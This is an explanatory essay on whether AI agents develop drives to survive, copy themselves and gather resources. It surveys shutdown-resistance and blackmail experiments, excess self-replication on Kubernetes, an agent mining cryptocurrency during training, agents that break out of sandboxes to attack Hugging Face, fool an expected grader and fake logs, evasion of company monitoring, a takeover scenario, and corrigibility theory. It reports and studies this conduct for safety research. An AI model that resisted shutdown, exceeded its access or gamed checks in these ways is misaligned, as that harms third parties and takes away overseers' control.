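If every copy has the same weights and the same fixed prompt, and none keeps notes, there is almost no variation for selection to act on. The thousandth copy would be as indifferent to its own survival as the first. It might still reason its way to self-protection in a situation the first copy never met, especially if its task had no clear end. But the original would have had the same tendency, so developers could in principle find it by testing one copy in many situations.

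If copies can edit their prompts, keep memories or train further, indifference will probably not last in a large population that survives for many generations. An indifferent copy makes no effort to copy itself or avoid removal, so any variant that does either has an advantage, however the change arose. Testing the original system would not reveal this drive, because it would not exist yet.

It is unknown how long selection would take to produce a drive to persist or spread. Hintze's population changed greatly in 16 generations, which would take about seven weeks at one generation every three days, but those were tiny models that made many copying errors. The Toronto worm averaged 5.1 generations in a week. Selection would probably have little time to act if defenders ended an outbreak within days, but an outbreak that lasted for months could produce copies quite unlike the first.

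Selection can also end the process, as it did in Hintze's frozen populations. A line of agents that stopped editing its files would keep the tendencies it had at that point. If it stopped early, the copies could remain indifferent to their own survival, but if it stopped only after becoming good at spreading, it would pass on its drive unchanged.

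## Do current models try to survive, copy themselves or gather resources?

In tests and during training, current models have made copies that nobody asked for, avoided shutdown, and used computing power for unapproved purposes. Most were working on a task at the time, and their behaviour usually changed when the task or its wording changed. So far, there is little evidence of a model that tries to survive or spread regardless of its task.

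Unlike the replication experiments by Air and colleagues and others, tests of propensity do not tell agents to copy themselves, although their set-ups can still encourage it. A model that resists shutdown in such a test may have a standing drive to survive, or it may resist only because it can't finish its task once it is off. The prompt may also resemble a story in which an AI fights for its life, which the model continues because it learned to write by predicting human text. If researchers change the test, the results should differ depending on which explanation is right.

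| Change to the test | Standing drive to survive | Means to finish the task | Imitation of a story |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown comes after the task is done | Still resists | Complies | May resist if the scene still resembles the story |
| The prompt makes clear that shutdown comes first | Still resists, at least sometimes | Complies | Usually complies, because the prompt no longer sets up a struggle |
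| The task changes | Behaves much the same | Does whatever the new task needs | Depends on the details of the scene |
| Another model faces shutdown | Has little reason to act | Acts only if it needs the other model | May come to the other model's aid |

### Copying under pressure of work

*Dive into the Agent Matrix* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents would copy themselves while doing an ordinary job. Each agent ran an online service on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs across a cluster of machines and can copy a program with a single command. The agent was part of the service, so copying the service also copied the agent. For models available only through their developers, the new copy contained the agent's software and settings but not the model's weights.

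In one scenario, requests piled up and the agent had to bring response times back to a healthy level. The prompt did not mention copying, but the job required three running copies, and a human administrator would also have added copies. The researchers therefore measured excess copying. Their "overuse rate" is the share of trials in which an agent made more copies than the job needed, and their "aggregate overuse count" adds up the copies from all ten trials. Their risk score is the share of trials with at least one new copy, multiplied by the average of the overuse rate and the count rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. Claude Sonnet 4 did the job in every trial without making an extra copy, and scored 0.05. Qwen2.5-72B also did the job every time but always made too many copies, and scored 1.00.

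In the other scenario, an automated process kept shutting down copies of the service to free up resources. The prompt told the agent that its "primary mission" was to keep the service continuously available. The researchers counted a trial as a full success only if the agent set up a separate installation that the process would not remove. They describe this as a test of how the agent behaves when its survival is threatened, but keeping the service running was also its assigned job. The prompt therefore strongly encouraged the agent to persist, though it did not order it to copy itself.

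The table gives the overuse rate for some of the models in both scenarios.

| Model | Too many requests | Service under removal |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 0% |
| QwQ-32B | 100% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 60% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 80% |
| GPT-4o | 10% | 60% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10% | 80% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0% | 70% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0% | 90% |

Zhang and colleagues concluded that more than half of the 21 agents had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication. Fourteen made too many copies in at least half of the trials in at least one of the two scenarios, but only one, a version of Qwen3-32B, did so in both. The Claude models went from the most restrained in one scenario to among the least restrained in the other, and Qwen2.5-72B did the reverse. A consistent drive to spread should have made the same models copy too much in both scenarios.

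Much of the excess copying looks like the result of mistakes. Qwen3-8B sometimes added copies of whichever service came first in alphabetical order instead of its own, which would do nothing for its survival. Reasoning before acting also cut the overuse rate in the scenario with too many requests, from 70% to 50% for Qwen3-8B and from 100% to 80% for Qwen3-32B. In one trial with this step, Qwen3-8B went from one copy to two without any improvement, then checked whether the new copy had started before adding more. Without the step, it tended to jump straight to a larger number, such as five.

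The researchers then gave four of the models the first job again, with a rule against consuming or interfering with any of the cluster's resources. o4-mini made copies in two of ten trials, down from nine, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped making them. Qwen3-32B, running without reasoning, still made copies in nine. Zhang and colleagues' figures show Claude Sonnet 4 making copies in every trial, though never more than the job needed, although they write that the Claude models all stopped.

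Finally, Zhang and colleagues kept the rule and added a warning that an agent that failed would be shut down and replaced. o4-mini made copies in three trials instead of two, and too many copies in two trials instead of none. They see this as a concerning tendency to disregard rules when self-preservation is at stake. But with only ten trials, a difference of one or two could easily be chance, and the other three models did not copy themselves more under threat. The effect of forbidding resource use is much better supported than the effect of threatening shutdown.

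### Resistance to shutdown

Reports of models trying to save themselves date from 2024. In tests that year, the evaluation company Apollo Research told some models to achieve a goal at all costs. The models then came across notes about a plan to replace them, and a few tried to copy what appeared to be their own weights to another server. Those models are now long out of date, and the prompt had emphasized the goal very strongly.

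Palisade Research used a much plainer set-up. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, regards it as the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Thirteen models worked through a list of maths problems, running a command to get each new one. Partway through, they received a warning that using the command again would run a script to shut them down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

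The researchers had told the models to solve the problems but hadn't told them to stay on, and nothing in the basic version gave shutdown priority. When the researchers added an instruction to allow shutdown, resistance fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's resistance fell to 67% when they explained that the instruction applied even if shutdown interrupted the task, and to 2% when they told it that the instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

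Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies the inner workings of models, built a similar test to find out why models behaved this way. It used a stricter standard, under which a model counted as complying only if it ran the command immediately after the warning. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 7% of the time with the basic prompt and 84% of the time when the prompt told it to allow shutdown. When the team made clear that shutdown took priority over the maths and that running the command was the way to comply, Gemini complied in all 1,000 runs. It also complied in all 1,000 runs when the prompt added that a newer model would replace it and that its machine would be wiped. The same instructions eliminated resistance in o3 and o4-mini.

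In the most informative version, the models received the shutdown request only after they had submitted their answers. All three complied every time, even without an instruction giving shutdown priority. A model with a strong drive to survive should have resisted here too, because shutdown would still have ended it.

Gemini was apparently also influenced by taking the test for a puzzle, in which even a warning might be part of the game. Its written reasoning treated the shutdown message this way in a third of its failures to comply under the basic prompt. When the prompt told it to allow shutdown, it failed less often, but 89% of those failures showed the same reasoning.

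Palisade's researchers largely accept this account. They replied that they had never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of it. They also noted that some of the models they tested still resisted shutdown when told that it took priority over every other instruction. Grok 4, the most resistant model when instructed to allow shutdown, was not among the three that DeepMind tested. Even a model with no failures in 1,000 runs could have a true failure rate of up to about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million such shutdowns.

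Thorstad gives four reasons not to infer from Palisade's results that future systems will resist shutdown when the stakes are catastrophic. The results come from a single task, that task involved no significant harm, most of the remaining resistance came from Grok 4, and clearer instructions can remove the resistance. These are good reasons to doubt a general survival drive, but they are less reassuring about accidents, because people who deploy agents often write instructions no clearer than Palisade's basic prompt.

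### Blackmail and loyalty

The same explanation fits a well-known Anthropic experiment less well. Thorstad recounts that Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down and was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

Anthropic also ran a version in which the models had no assigned goal and the planned replacement had the same priorities, so shutdown would not have set back any task. Most of the models tested still used blackmail. In their reasoning, they sometimes appealed directly to self-preservation, sometimes invented rules that permitted blackmail, and sometimes questioned whether the replacement would really have the same priorities. Anthropic suspected that the behavior came from a mixture of a desire to survive, poor reasoning and suspicion of the set-up.

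This is the best evidence among these experiments for a survival drive, but the test is also the most like fiction. An imminent deadline and a compromising secret are typical of thrillers, and a model continuing such a story would write the threat. Daily AI Bites (2026), an AI news site, quotes a later post in which Anthropic traced the behaviour to "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". According to that post, the later stages of training at the time had made the behaviour neither worse nor better.

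Imitation could also explain why models protect one another. Fortune (2026) reports that University of California researchers found models acting to preserve other models, a behavior they call "peer preservation". A drive to survive would give a model little reason to do this. The researchers suggest that the models may be reproducing a pattern in human writing, where people protect loved ones and even strangers, or may have a more general aversion to harming other agents.

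Neither study shows whether a model is merely continuing a story or has learned a lasting tendency from many such stories. Changing the setting would help distinguish the two. If the blackmail disappeared when the same shutdown was announced in a dull maintenance notice, the original scene would be the more likely cause. If it persisted across many dull settings, it would count as a drive under the definition used here, even if the model had learned it from fiction.

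### The agent that mined cryptocurrency

The Alibaba-linked agent ROME mined cryptocurrency during ordinary training, not in a safety test. *Let It Flow* (2025) reports that the team was training ROME to write software and use tools. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of suspicious traffic from the training servers, some of it typical of cryptocurrency mining.

The team first suspected a faulty setting or an outside attacker. But the alerts recurred at irregular intervals, and they coincided with times when the agent was running code. The agent had been trying to reach other parts of the internal network, and once opened a remote-access connection to an outside computer. It had also diverted GPUs from training to cryptocurrency mining.

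No prompt asked for the mining or the connection, and the tasks required neither, so this behaviour was the least invited of those described here. It is also hard to explain. *Let It Flow* calls the mining an "instrumental side effect" of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn reward. But an instrumental action serves a goal, and mined coins would not have helped the agent with its tasks. To build up funds, the agent would also have had to keep the coins and find a way to spend them, and the paper does not describe it doing either.

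The agent may instead have been trying out many commands and hit on some that often appear in its training text alongside servers with powerful GPUs. In that case, it was imitating people when it mined, not carrying out a plan. The published evidence doesn't show which explanation is right. Removing the reward for the task, or running the agent on machines without GPUs, might show whether it was seeking computing power, money or nothing in particular.

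### Agents at cross purposes

Agents can also fight over resources when their instructions conflict. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test in which three Claude agents used self-replicating malware against one another. Each had to rewrite the same software in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in real use, and ran the test 120 times for each model, with each run lasting four hours.

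With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were deliberately obstructing them. They disabled one another's accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as somebody else's. The prompt had not told them to attack, but they could not all complete their assignments, and they had enough access to lock one another out.

The way the conflict ended depended heavily on the model. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, whereas most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. The Mythos models often locked the other agents out before reaching an agreement, so greater ability did not simply make the agents more peaceful. In some truces, agents removed their malicious code, apologised and asked for a human to step in. In several Mythos 5 runs, they held a contest to see which version of the software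 performed best, and the losers gave up their assignments.

Nobody threatened to shut the agents down, so the test provides little evidence about survival, but it provides more about resource-seeking. The agents fought for control of a machine because they needed it for their work, and the self-replicating programs served the same purpose. Many agents stopped fighting once they understood that the others had conflicting orders. An agent that wanted control for its own sake would have had less reason to stop.

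In another of Anthropic's experiments, agents exhausted a shared resource even though none had any reason to attack another. They had to submit jobs to a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. Instances of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation, so when each tries to get a little more capacity, together they can overwhelm a system without any drive to accumulate resources.

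### What evaluators have not seen

According to the UK government, none of the models AISI had tested by December 2025 showed "harmful or spontaneous behaviour". AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published that month, found only limited evidence that models replicate unprompted outside controlled environments.

This absence is weaker evidence than it sounds. Agents in AISI's replication tests are told to do the tasks, so the tests don't show whether they would try to copy themselves unprompted. AISI's researchers searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for models that underperformed on purpose without being told to, and found none. The report describes no similar search for models that tried to copy themselves. Evaluators would probably notice an agent that openly moved its weights to another server, but they might miss a small step in that direction.

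By August 2026, the government's general statement was out of date. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber security test, run 122 times across seven models, in which agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within bounds, though agents misbehaved in some runs where it was solvable.

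Some of these actions amounted to resource-seeking. One agent created several false identities online, and another left public instructions so that agents in other runs could reuse its accounts and files, which some did. Its work therefore outlasted its own run, but the agents were all trying to solve the same challenge, and AISI attributes their behaviour to persistence at the task. AISI found that no agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and it describes no attempt by an agent to copy itself. Since the model was already deceiving strangers to get its way, this is fairly good evidence that copying was not a priority, at least when copying would not have helped.

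In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic listed a model copying itself to outside servers as one of eight routes to catastrophic sabotage, according to the news site SOFX. Anthropic judged the overall risk "very low but not negligible", largely because Opus 4.6 resembled earlier models that had been widely used without warning signs. That record may not carry over to a model trained differently. When AISI examined how models cheat on its tests in July 2026, it found that the methods varied widely between models and that training techniques, not just raw ability, had a substantial influence.

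### Does it matter why a model resists?

Together, the experiments suggest that most of the copying, resistance to shutdown and fights over machines came from models trying to complete their tasks. Imitation probably contributes to the blackmail and to models' protection of one another. There is the least evidence for a standing drive to survive, though the experiments could miss a weak one if clear instructions always overrode it.

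Some researchers don't find this distinction very reassuring. A model with no lasting goal of surviving could still conclude in each session that it can't finish its job if it is shut down. It would then resist shutdown across many different jobs, and the people trying to stop it would face much the same problem as if it had a survival drive. The reasoning is the same as in Omohundro's chess robot example, except that the goal comes from the user's prompt.

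The opposing view is that when a goal comes from a prompt, an instruction in the prompt can also limit it. If telling a model that shutdown takes priority works reliably, a developer can add that sentence to every assignment, whereas a drive built into the weights might override it. The DeepMind results support this view for three models on one short task, but the sentence that worked named shutdown explicitly. Nobody can list in advance every unwanted step that might help with a year-long assignment, and a model told only to respect the user's wishes may still take a step it hasn't recognised as unwelcome.

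The disagreement is therefore about whether instructions will still restrain models as tasks become longer and training rewards persistence more heavily. The AISI incident is a warning because its agents had no instruction against deceiving people, and AISI had not thought they would need one. The incident also makes it harder to classify a system as indifferent, because the same model can accept shutdown after a maths quiz but go to great lengths to keep a service running when that is its job. Developers therefore have to test for indifference on tasks like those the model will actually do.

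## How much harm can a system do without copying itself or wanting to survive?

A system that never copies itself and never resists shutdown can do a lot of harm before anybody shuts it down. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to pass a test, and investigators who examined their motives did not find survival or copying among them.

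### Four routes to harm

Such a system could cause a disaster with one action that it has permission to take. Suppose the hypothetical hospital system confuses micrograms with milligrams and orders a thousand times the right dose of a drug for every patient. It wouldn't resist being switched off, but that wouldn't help patients who had already received the drug. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a post by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorts possible disasters by whether they involve a "rogue deployment", meaning a model running without its developer's safety measures. The hospital's error would not involve one, because every safeguard would be in place but fail to catch the mistake in time.

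A system can also do damage as a side effect of working hard at its task. On 4 July, OpenAI's agents sent so much traffic to an internal server that it crashed. The crash didn't benefit the agents, which had been relying on that server to get around the limits of their tests.

People can misuse a system that has no aims of its own. Its indifference to survival doesn't prevent this, and may suit a criminal who wants a tool that stops when told to and leaves no copies for the police to find. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* predicts that attackers will deliberately use groups of agents like the ones in July, and that their attacks will be more sophisticated.

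Finally, a rare fault is likely to appear somewhere if people launch enough instances. If a model goes badly wrong in one run out of 10,000, the chance of at least one failure is 63% in 10,000 runs and 99% in 50,000. The instances also share weights, so they tend to produce the same ideas. In July, one agent set up a personal mailbox so that other agents could leave it messages. About five hours later, another agent came up with the same idea, apparently without having seen the first mailbox.

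### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability in which each agent has to use a known flaw in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. OpenAI had turned off its usual safeguards against cyber misuse to measure the models' full ability. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each in a sandbox that was supposed to cut it off from the internet and the other agents. According to Greenblatt, about 95% of the agents involved in the attack were instances of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had trained the research model to be highly persistent and to work well with other agents.

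Many of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that no model has ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer OpenAI let them work.

The agents could install software from a shared internal server, and on 8 July one of them used it to leave a request for help. That agent had concluded that its task was impossible because the flaw it was supposed to use had no effect on the rest of the program. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were exchanging messages, and by 13 July about 1,200 had sent over 70,000 messages and files. Another agent, with the same task as the first but a much larger budget, took over the first agent's notes and began handing out work. While it was active, it issued roughly a tenth of all assignments.

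The habit had started in May, during training, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on the server asking whether anybody had it. Other agents found the note and began leaving their own. OpenAI trains its models to cooperate through an official tool, and believes they generalised from this to improvised channels. When such cooperation helped an agent succeed, training reinforced it.

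The agents soon worked out how to generate the right flag for any task without solving it. But the ExploitGym research paper, which they had read, led them to expect that an automated grader would check their logs and fail them for getting the flag the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and received full marks. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to fool the grader they expected, and many aimed to learn how it worked from private data at Hugging Face.

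OpenAI's account puts more weight on agents looking for solutions to steal, but interest in the grader was also common. Greenblatt and two investigators from METR had an AI model sort the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Ninety-seven wanted access to the grader or information about it, and 89 wanted solutions or records of other agents' attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators did not have time to check the model's sorting carefully.

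On 10 July, an agent found working Hugging Face login credentials that users had left exposed online, and shared them. The next day, agents began running their own commands on Hugging Face's servers. In less than 13 hours, they went from the first server to administrator-level access in several parts of the company's systems. They ran code on 41 servers, downloaded four private code repositories and copied some private data. They also took over a computing environment belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as a base.

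Most of the attackers, including all the main coordinators, stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that some outside process ended their runs unexpectedly. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI didn't know that its agents were involved until 20 July, when it connected the attack to suspicious activity it had detected in its own systems the day before.

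OpenAI saw signs of trouble before the attack began. On 27 June, responders traced an alert to ExploitGym agents that were using the shared server to pass messages and reach other machines, but the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. After the server crashed on 4 July, OpenAI found that agents had gained administrator access to it. The company rebuilt the server, fixed the flaw the agents had used and resumed testing on 7 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

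Oliver Sourbut's October 2026 classification includes breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of test environments. It also includes two types that were still hypothetical, full escape and the secret infiltration of an AI company by its own model. The July agents broke out of OpenAI's sandboxes and into Hugging Face. They did not achieve full escape, because their models ran on OpenAI's computers throughout. They came closer to infiltration on 19 July, when agents gained administrator control of part of OpenAI's research systems, but OpenAI does not report that they used that control to run the model for themselves.

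The incident was one of several. *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026), from the security policy institute IST, discusses three incidents that summer in which OpenAI or Anthropic models broke through their limits and acted against real systems without authorisation. IST placed all three at Level 2 on its own scale of loss of control.

### What the agents did and did not want

The agents were not fully indifferent systems. Of the 100 whose reasoning the investigators sorted, 66 expressed a broader interest in shared infrastructure or credentials. They were resource-seeking because they were gathering access that their task did not allow, though in most cases they seem to have wanted it to pass the test.

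The evidence suggests, however, that the agents had no strong drive to survive. They repeatedly volunteered for experiments that could crash their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One group asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it accepted "permadeath". The volunteer agreed, believing it had already spoiled its own chance of passing. Another agent, with a very large budget left, hesitated but then wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." An agent with a strong drive to keep running should have been much harder to persuade.

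However, these volunteers are not a random sample. Agents recruiting for the experiments looked for others whose budgets were nearly spent, and sometimes pressured them heavily. One recruit tried to delay its experiment by two hours, noting that the step was irreversible and that its "gut" was against throwing away the rest of its budget. It then seems to have given in. It might have been reluctant to stop running, but the loss it mentioned was its task budget.

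Neither investigation describes an agent copying its weights or setting up another instance of itself. It is less clear whether the agents tried to keep resources after their tasks. Some passed on their notes as their runs were ending, and others reported what they had learned even though they would not benefit. OpenAI later removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 19 July, agents running a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. The agents in the UK AI Security Institute's test had similarly left reusable accounts. The access therefore outlasted the agents that obtained it, but the reasoning that investigators quote is about helping other agents with their tests, not holding power for its own sake.

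The investigators did not search specifically for a wish to survive, and their work covered events only up to 13 July. They could not run the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. They and OpenAI had also agreed not to address whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. The reports therefore give good reason to think that the attack did not need a survival drive, but they can't establish that the model had none.

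Commentators writing in July had less evidence than the investigators did later. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* called it a perfect example of an AI pursuing success at its task in unintended ways, and left open whether the model knew it was doing wrong. The investigators found that it often did. Agents wrote that they had permission to attack only their assigned target, and one noted that the attack was out of scope but the "task impossible, peers doing it". A cyber security expert quoted by Loughborough University was right that poor containment is not evidence of an AI choosing to escape. But the expert's claim that the system did what it had been told is doubtful, because the instructions allowed agents to use only the assigned flaw.

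The UK AI Security Institute's test is a better example of agents exploiting vague instructions than what happened at Hugging Face, where the agents knew the rule and broke it. After reading the test's prompt, Schneier (2026) concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models, like a genie granting a wish, had found loopholes in the rules.

Ethical objections sometimes stopped the agents. One refused to take part because it considered the attack malicious. Another had a key that could have deleted running machines at Hugging Face and decided not to delete them, though it continued with the attack. If that one agent had chosen differently, the damage could have been much worse. In about 1,300 agent records, the investigators found between three and six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which an agent did so.

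Instructions also made a large difference. After the incident, OpenAI found that agents in ExploitGym compromised outside systems less than a hundredth as often when given the prompt and harness from its coding product. That is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about very large numbers of agents, because once one agent had found the credentials, all the others could get them from the message board.

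### Staying inside the company

An AI could run without permission on its developer's own computers. In May 2026, METR published a study of the most capable models inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a "minimal" rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR did not think the agents could hide a large one from an active investigation, or keep one going if the company seriously tried to shut it down. It expected sturdier deployments to become much more plausible within months.

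The podcast host Robert Wiblin put the conclusion more strongly, writing that AI models now have the means, motive and opportunity to do this in pursuit of their own goals, such as acquiring more computing power. METR's evidence about motive is weaker than his claim suggests. METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear to have finished. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power.

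To test the companies' defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a hostile AI. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. The software would have caught the attempt almost at once if it had also been reading the researcher's notes and plans. METR concluded that it would be very hard for current models to do the same, because companies can read much of what their models write while reasoning.

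The July incident fits METR's findings fairly well. OpenAI knew that the agents were running, but not that they had organised themselves or what they were doing. The agents could not have withstood a determined response, and OpenAI stopped the ExploitGym tests within about a day of the alert on 19 July. Before that, though, the agents had been active for 11 days.

Redwood Research's *Prioritizing threats for AI control* argues that a rogue deployment inside a company can be substantially worse than an AI that steals its own weights and runs them elsewhere, because the rogue deployment might have access to far more computing power. Escaped copies would have to earn or steal every processor they used, while a hidden group of agents at an AI company would start out among some of the largest collections of processors in the world, which the company already maintains and powers.

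### How the dangers differ

The table compares a single system with one that copies itself and gathers resources.

| | Single system | Replicating and resource-seeking system |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Can start with thousands of instances | Has to grow from a few copies |
| Peak harm | Depends on the access and computing power that its operator provides or that it can break into | Depends on how many machines it can take over or rent, and how able its model is |
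| Duration | Ends when the operator stops every instance, though access it left behind may remain | Can last as long as copies appear faster than defenders remove them |
| Reversibility | Stopping it prevents further harm but doesn't undo what it has done | Past harm is just as hard to undo, and defenders may fail to stop more |
| Tracing | The operator has logs of what it did | No one party has the logs |
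| Points of control | One operator | Many machines, cloud companies and payment services |

The difference in speed can be very large. Seven hundred agents do 700 agent-days of work in one day. In the earlier example, one escaped copy and its descendants doubled in number every 5.3 days while defenders removed them slowly. That population would take about five weeks, on average, to do the same amount of work. If it still had room to grow, it would do as much again in the next five days. A single system can therefore do more before anyone has time to react, but the replicator becomes more dangerous the longer the reaction takes.

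The July attack was easier to trace because it had one operator. Hugging Face's investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server, and on 20 July the two companies found that they were investigating the same stolen credentials. Even so, the outside investigators spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of AI to work out what the agents had done. They needed AI to read most of the records, many of which were millions of words or word fragments long, and agents had faked small parts of about 7% of the records. If the agents had been running on rented servers under a hundred false names, the investigators would have had to find the records before they could read them.

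Having a single operator also did not mean that everything could be shut off at once. OpenAI ended the tests on 20 July but did not stop all use of the research model until 25 July. On 29 July, it found and shut down another version from the same family. Nothing suggests that this version was hiding. A large company runs many models, and finding every instance takes time even when none of them resists.

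### Which is the worse danger?

A highly capable single system may be more dangerous than a replicator because it starts with what a replicator would have to acquire. It runs the newest model on the best hardware, and people give it access to their work because it is useful. Any replicator able to cause a catastrophe would probably have been dangerous before it escaped. Being able to shut a system down also helps only if someone does it in time. In July, the attackers got deep into Hugging Face's systems in less than 13 hours, and their operator found out a week after the attack had ended.

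Ajeya Cotra takes this argument furthest in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra, who was one of the METR investigators but wrote in a personal capacity, felt that the incident was more than halfway from the AI cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. In Cotra's scenario, agents set up a lasting hidden deployment inside an AI company and weaken the systems that should detect it. They then draw in newer and more capable models as the company develops them. As people hand over more of the company's work, the agents gradually gain control of the company, and with it the development of future AI. By then, governments and armed forces might also depend on these AI systems. Cotra thought that agents would probably be able to set up a lasting hidden deployment within six months of August 2026.

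This scenario requires more than the July agents showed. They made little effort to hide from people, as Cotra acknowledges, and were trying to fool an automated grader within a few days. To take over a company, agents would have to pursue a shared aim for months or years, across several generations of models. That is a form of persistence, even if no agent copies its own weights. So the scenario supports the view that a rogue system is most dangerous inside an AI company, but not that the greatest danger is a system there that is indifferent to its own survival.

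The argument that replicators are worse is that people may be unable to stop them after discovering the problem. OpenAI could stop its agents, lock away the model and change its tests because the agents had nowhere else to run. If the agents had set up working copies on rented servers before 20 July, the same measures would have ended only the instances in OpenAI's own data centres. The other copies could have kept working, learned from their mistakes, and perhaps become harder to find. Recovery would then have been much harder than it usually is after harm that lasts only a week.

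Past incidents give this view some support. The NotPetya worm, which had no intelligence, did billions of dollars in damage, while 700 highly capable agents stole some data and code. The comparison is not quite fair, because NotPetya's makers built it to destroy, whereas the agents only sought information. But it shows how much more damage a program with few other abilities can do by copying itself.

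If two systems had the same abilities and access, the one that could also spread would be more dangerous, because it could do everything the other could and would be harder to stop. In practice, their abilities and access are unlikely to be equal. For now, the most capable models run inside the companies that made them, while an escaped replicator would more likely use a smaller or older model and would have to cover its own running costs. A catastrophe that takes days is therefore more likely to come from a single system, while one that builds up over months or years is more likely to come from a system that has spread.

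## Can an AI be built that accepts shutdown and does not spread?

OpenAI switched off its agents in July, but a developer might want stronger assurance that a system will stop when told to, do nothing to avoid the order, and copy itself only when asked. Since about 2010, researchers have worked on agents that accept shutdown. Training can now make some models much less likely to interfere with shutdown, but no method guarantees that they won't. An agent that accepts shutdown may also still copy itself to finish its work sooner.

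### Compensation for being switched off

Much of this research assumes a consistent maximiser of the kind Omohundro described, which picks the action with the highest average score. Suppose such an agent scores 10 if it keeps running and 0 if its operators shut it down. There is a 50% chance that they will press the shutdown button, and disabling the button would reduce the agent's score by 1. The agent would average 5 if it left the button alone and 9 if it disabled it, so it disables the button.

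Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a remedy called utility indifference. When someone presses the shutdown button, the agent receives a bonus equal to the score it loses by being shut down. The agent then scores 10 whether or not anyone presses the button, but only 9 if it disables the button, so it leaves the button alone.

The size of the bonus matters. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, proved that if it is too small, the agent will pay to prevent the button being pressed, and if it is too large, the agent will pay to bring that about. An agent of the second sort might do harm on purpose so that people would switch it off. No fixed bonus works for long either, because an agent that won a lottery would suddenly have more to lose from shutdown. Soares and colleagues therefore studied a version that recalculates the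 bonus for each action the agent considers:

bonus = (expected normal score if nobody presses the button) − (expected shutdown score if somebody does)

With this bonus, the agent expects the same total whether or not anyone presses the button. It therefore acts as if nobody will ever press it, which causes new problems.

Suppose the agent is about to write software to control heavy machinery on a building site. Making the machinery halt when somebody presses the button would take effort worth 0.1 points. The agent won't make that effort, because it plans as if nobody will press the button. A penalty of 1,000 points for machinery that keeps running after shutdown would make no difference, because the bonus would rise by 1,000 to cancel it. For the same reason, the agent has no motive to repair a broken button. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists wanting to preserve the switch among the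 aims of this research, so the formula fails to meet that aim.

The same flaw applies to copies. The agent doesn't aim to make copies that nobody can stop, but it won't make any effort to keep them stoppable, so it will make whichever kind is easiest to make.

Soares and colleagues also found that the agent may try to "manage the news". In their example, a coin toss gives the agent 10 points for heads and nothing for tails, so it expects 5 points if it just watches. But it can build a small arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The agent counts only the cases where the button isn't pressed, and those are now all heads, so it expects 10. A more capable agent could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed. According to Soares and colleagues, Armstrong's own version avoids the problem with successors, but the agent still acts on false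 beliefs and takes bad bets.

They wanted a broader property, which they called corrigibility. A corrigible agent tolerates or helps with attempts to switch it off or change it, and doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers. It repairs safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it when it modifies itself or builds other agents, which would include copies of itself.

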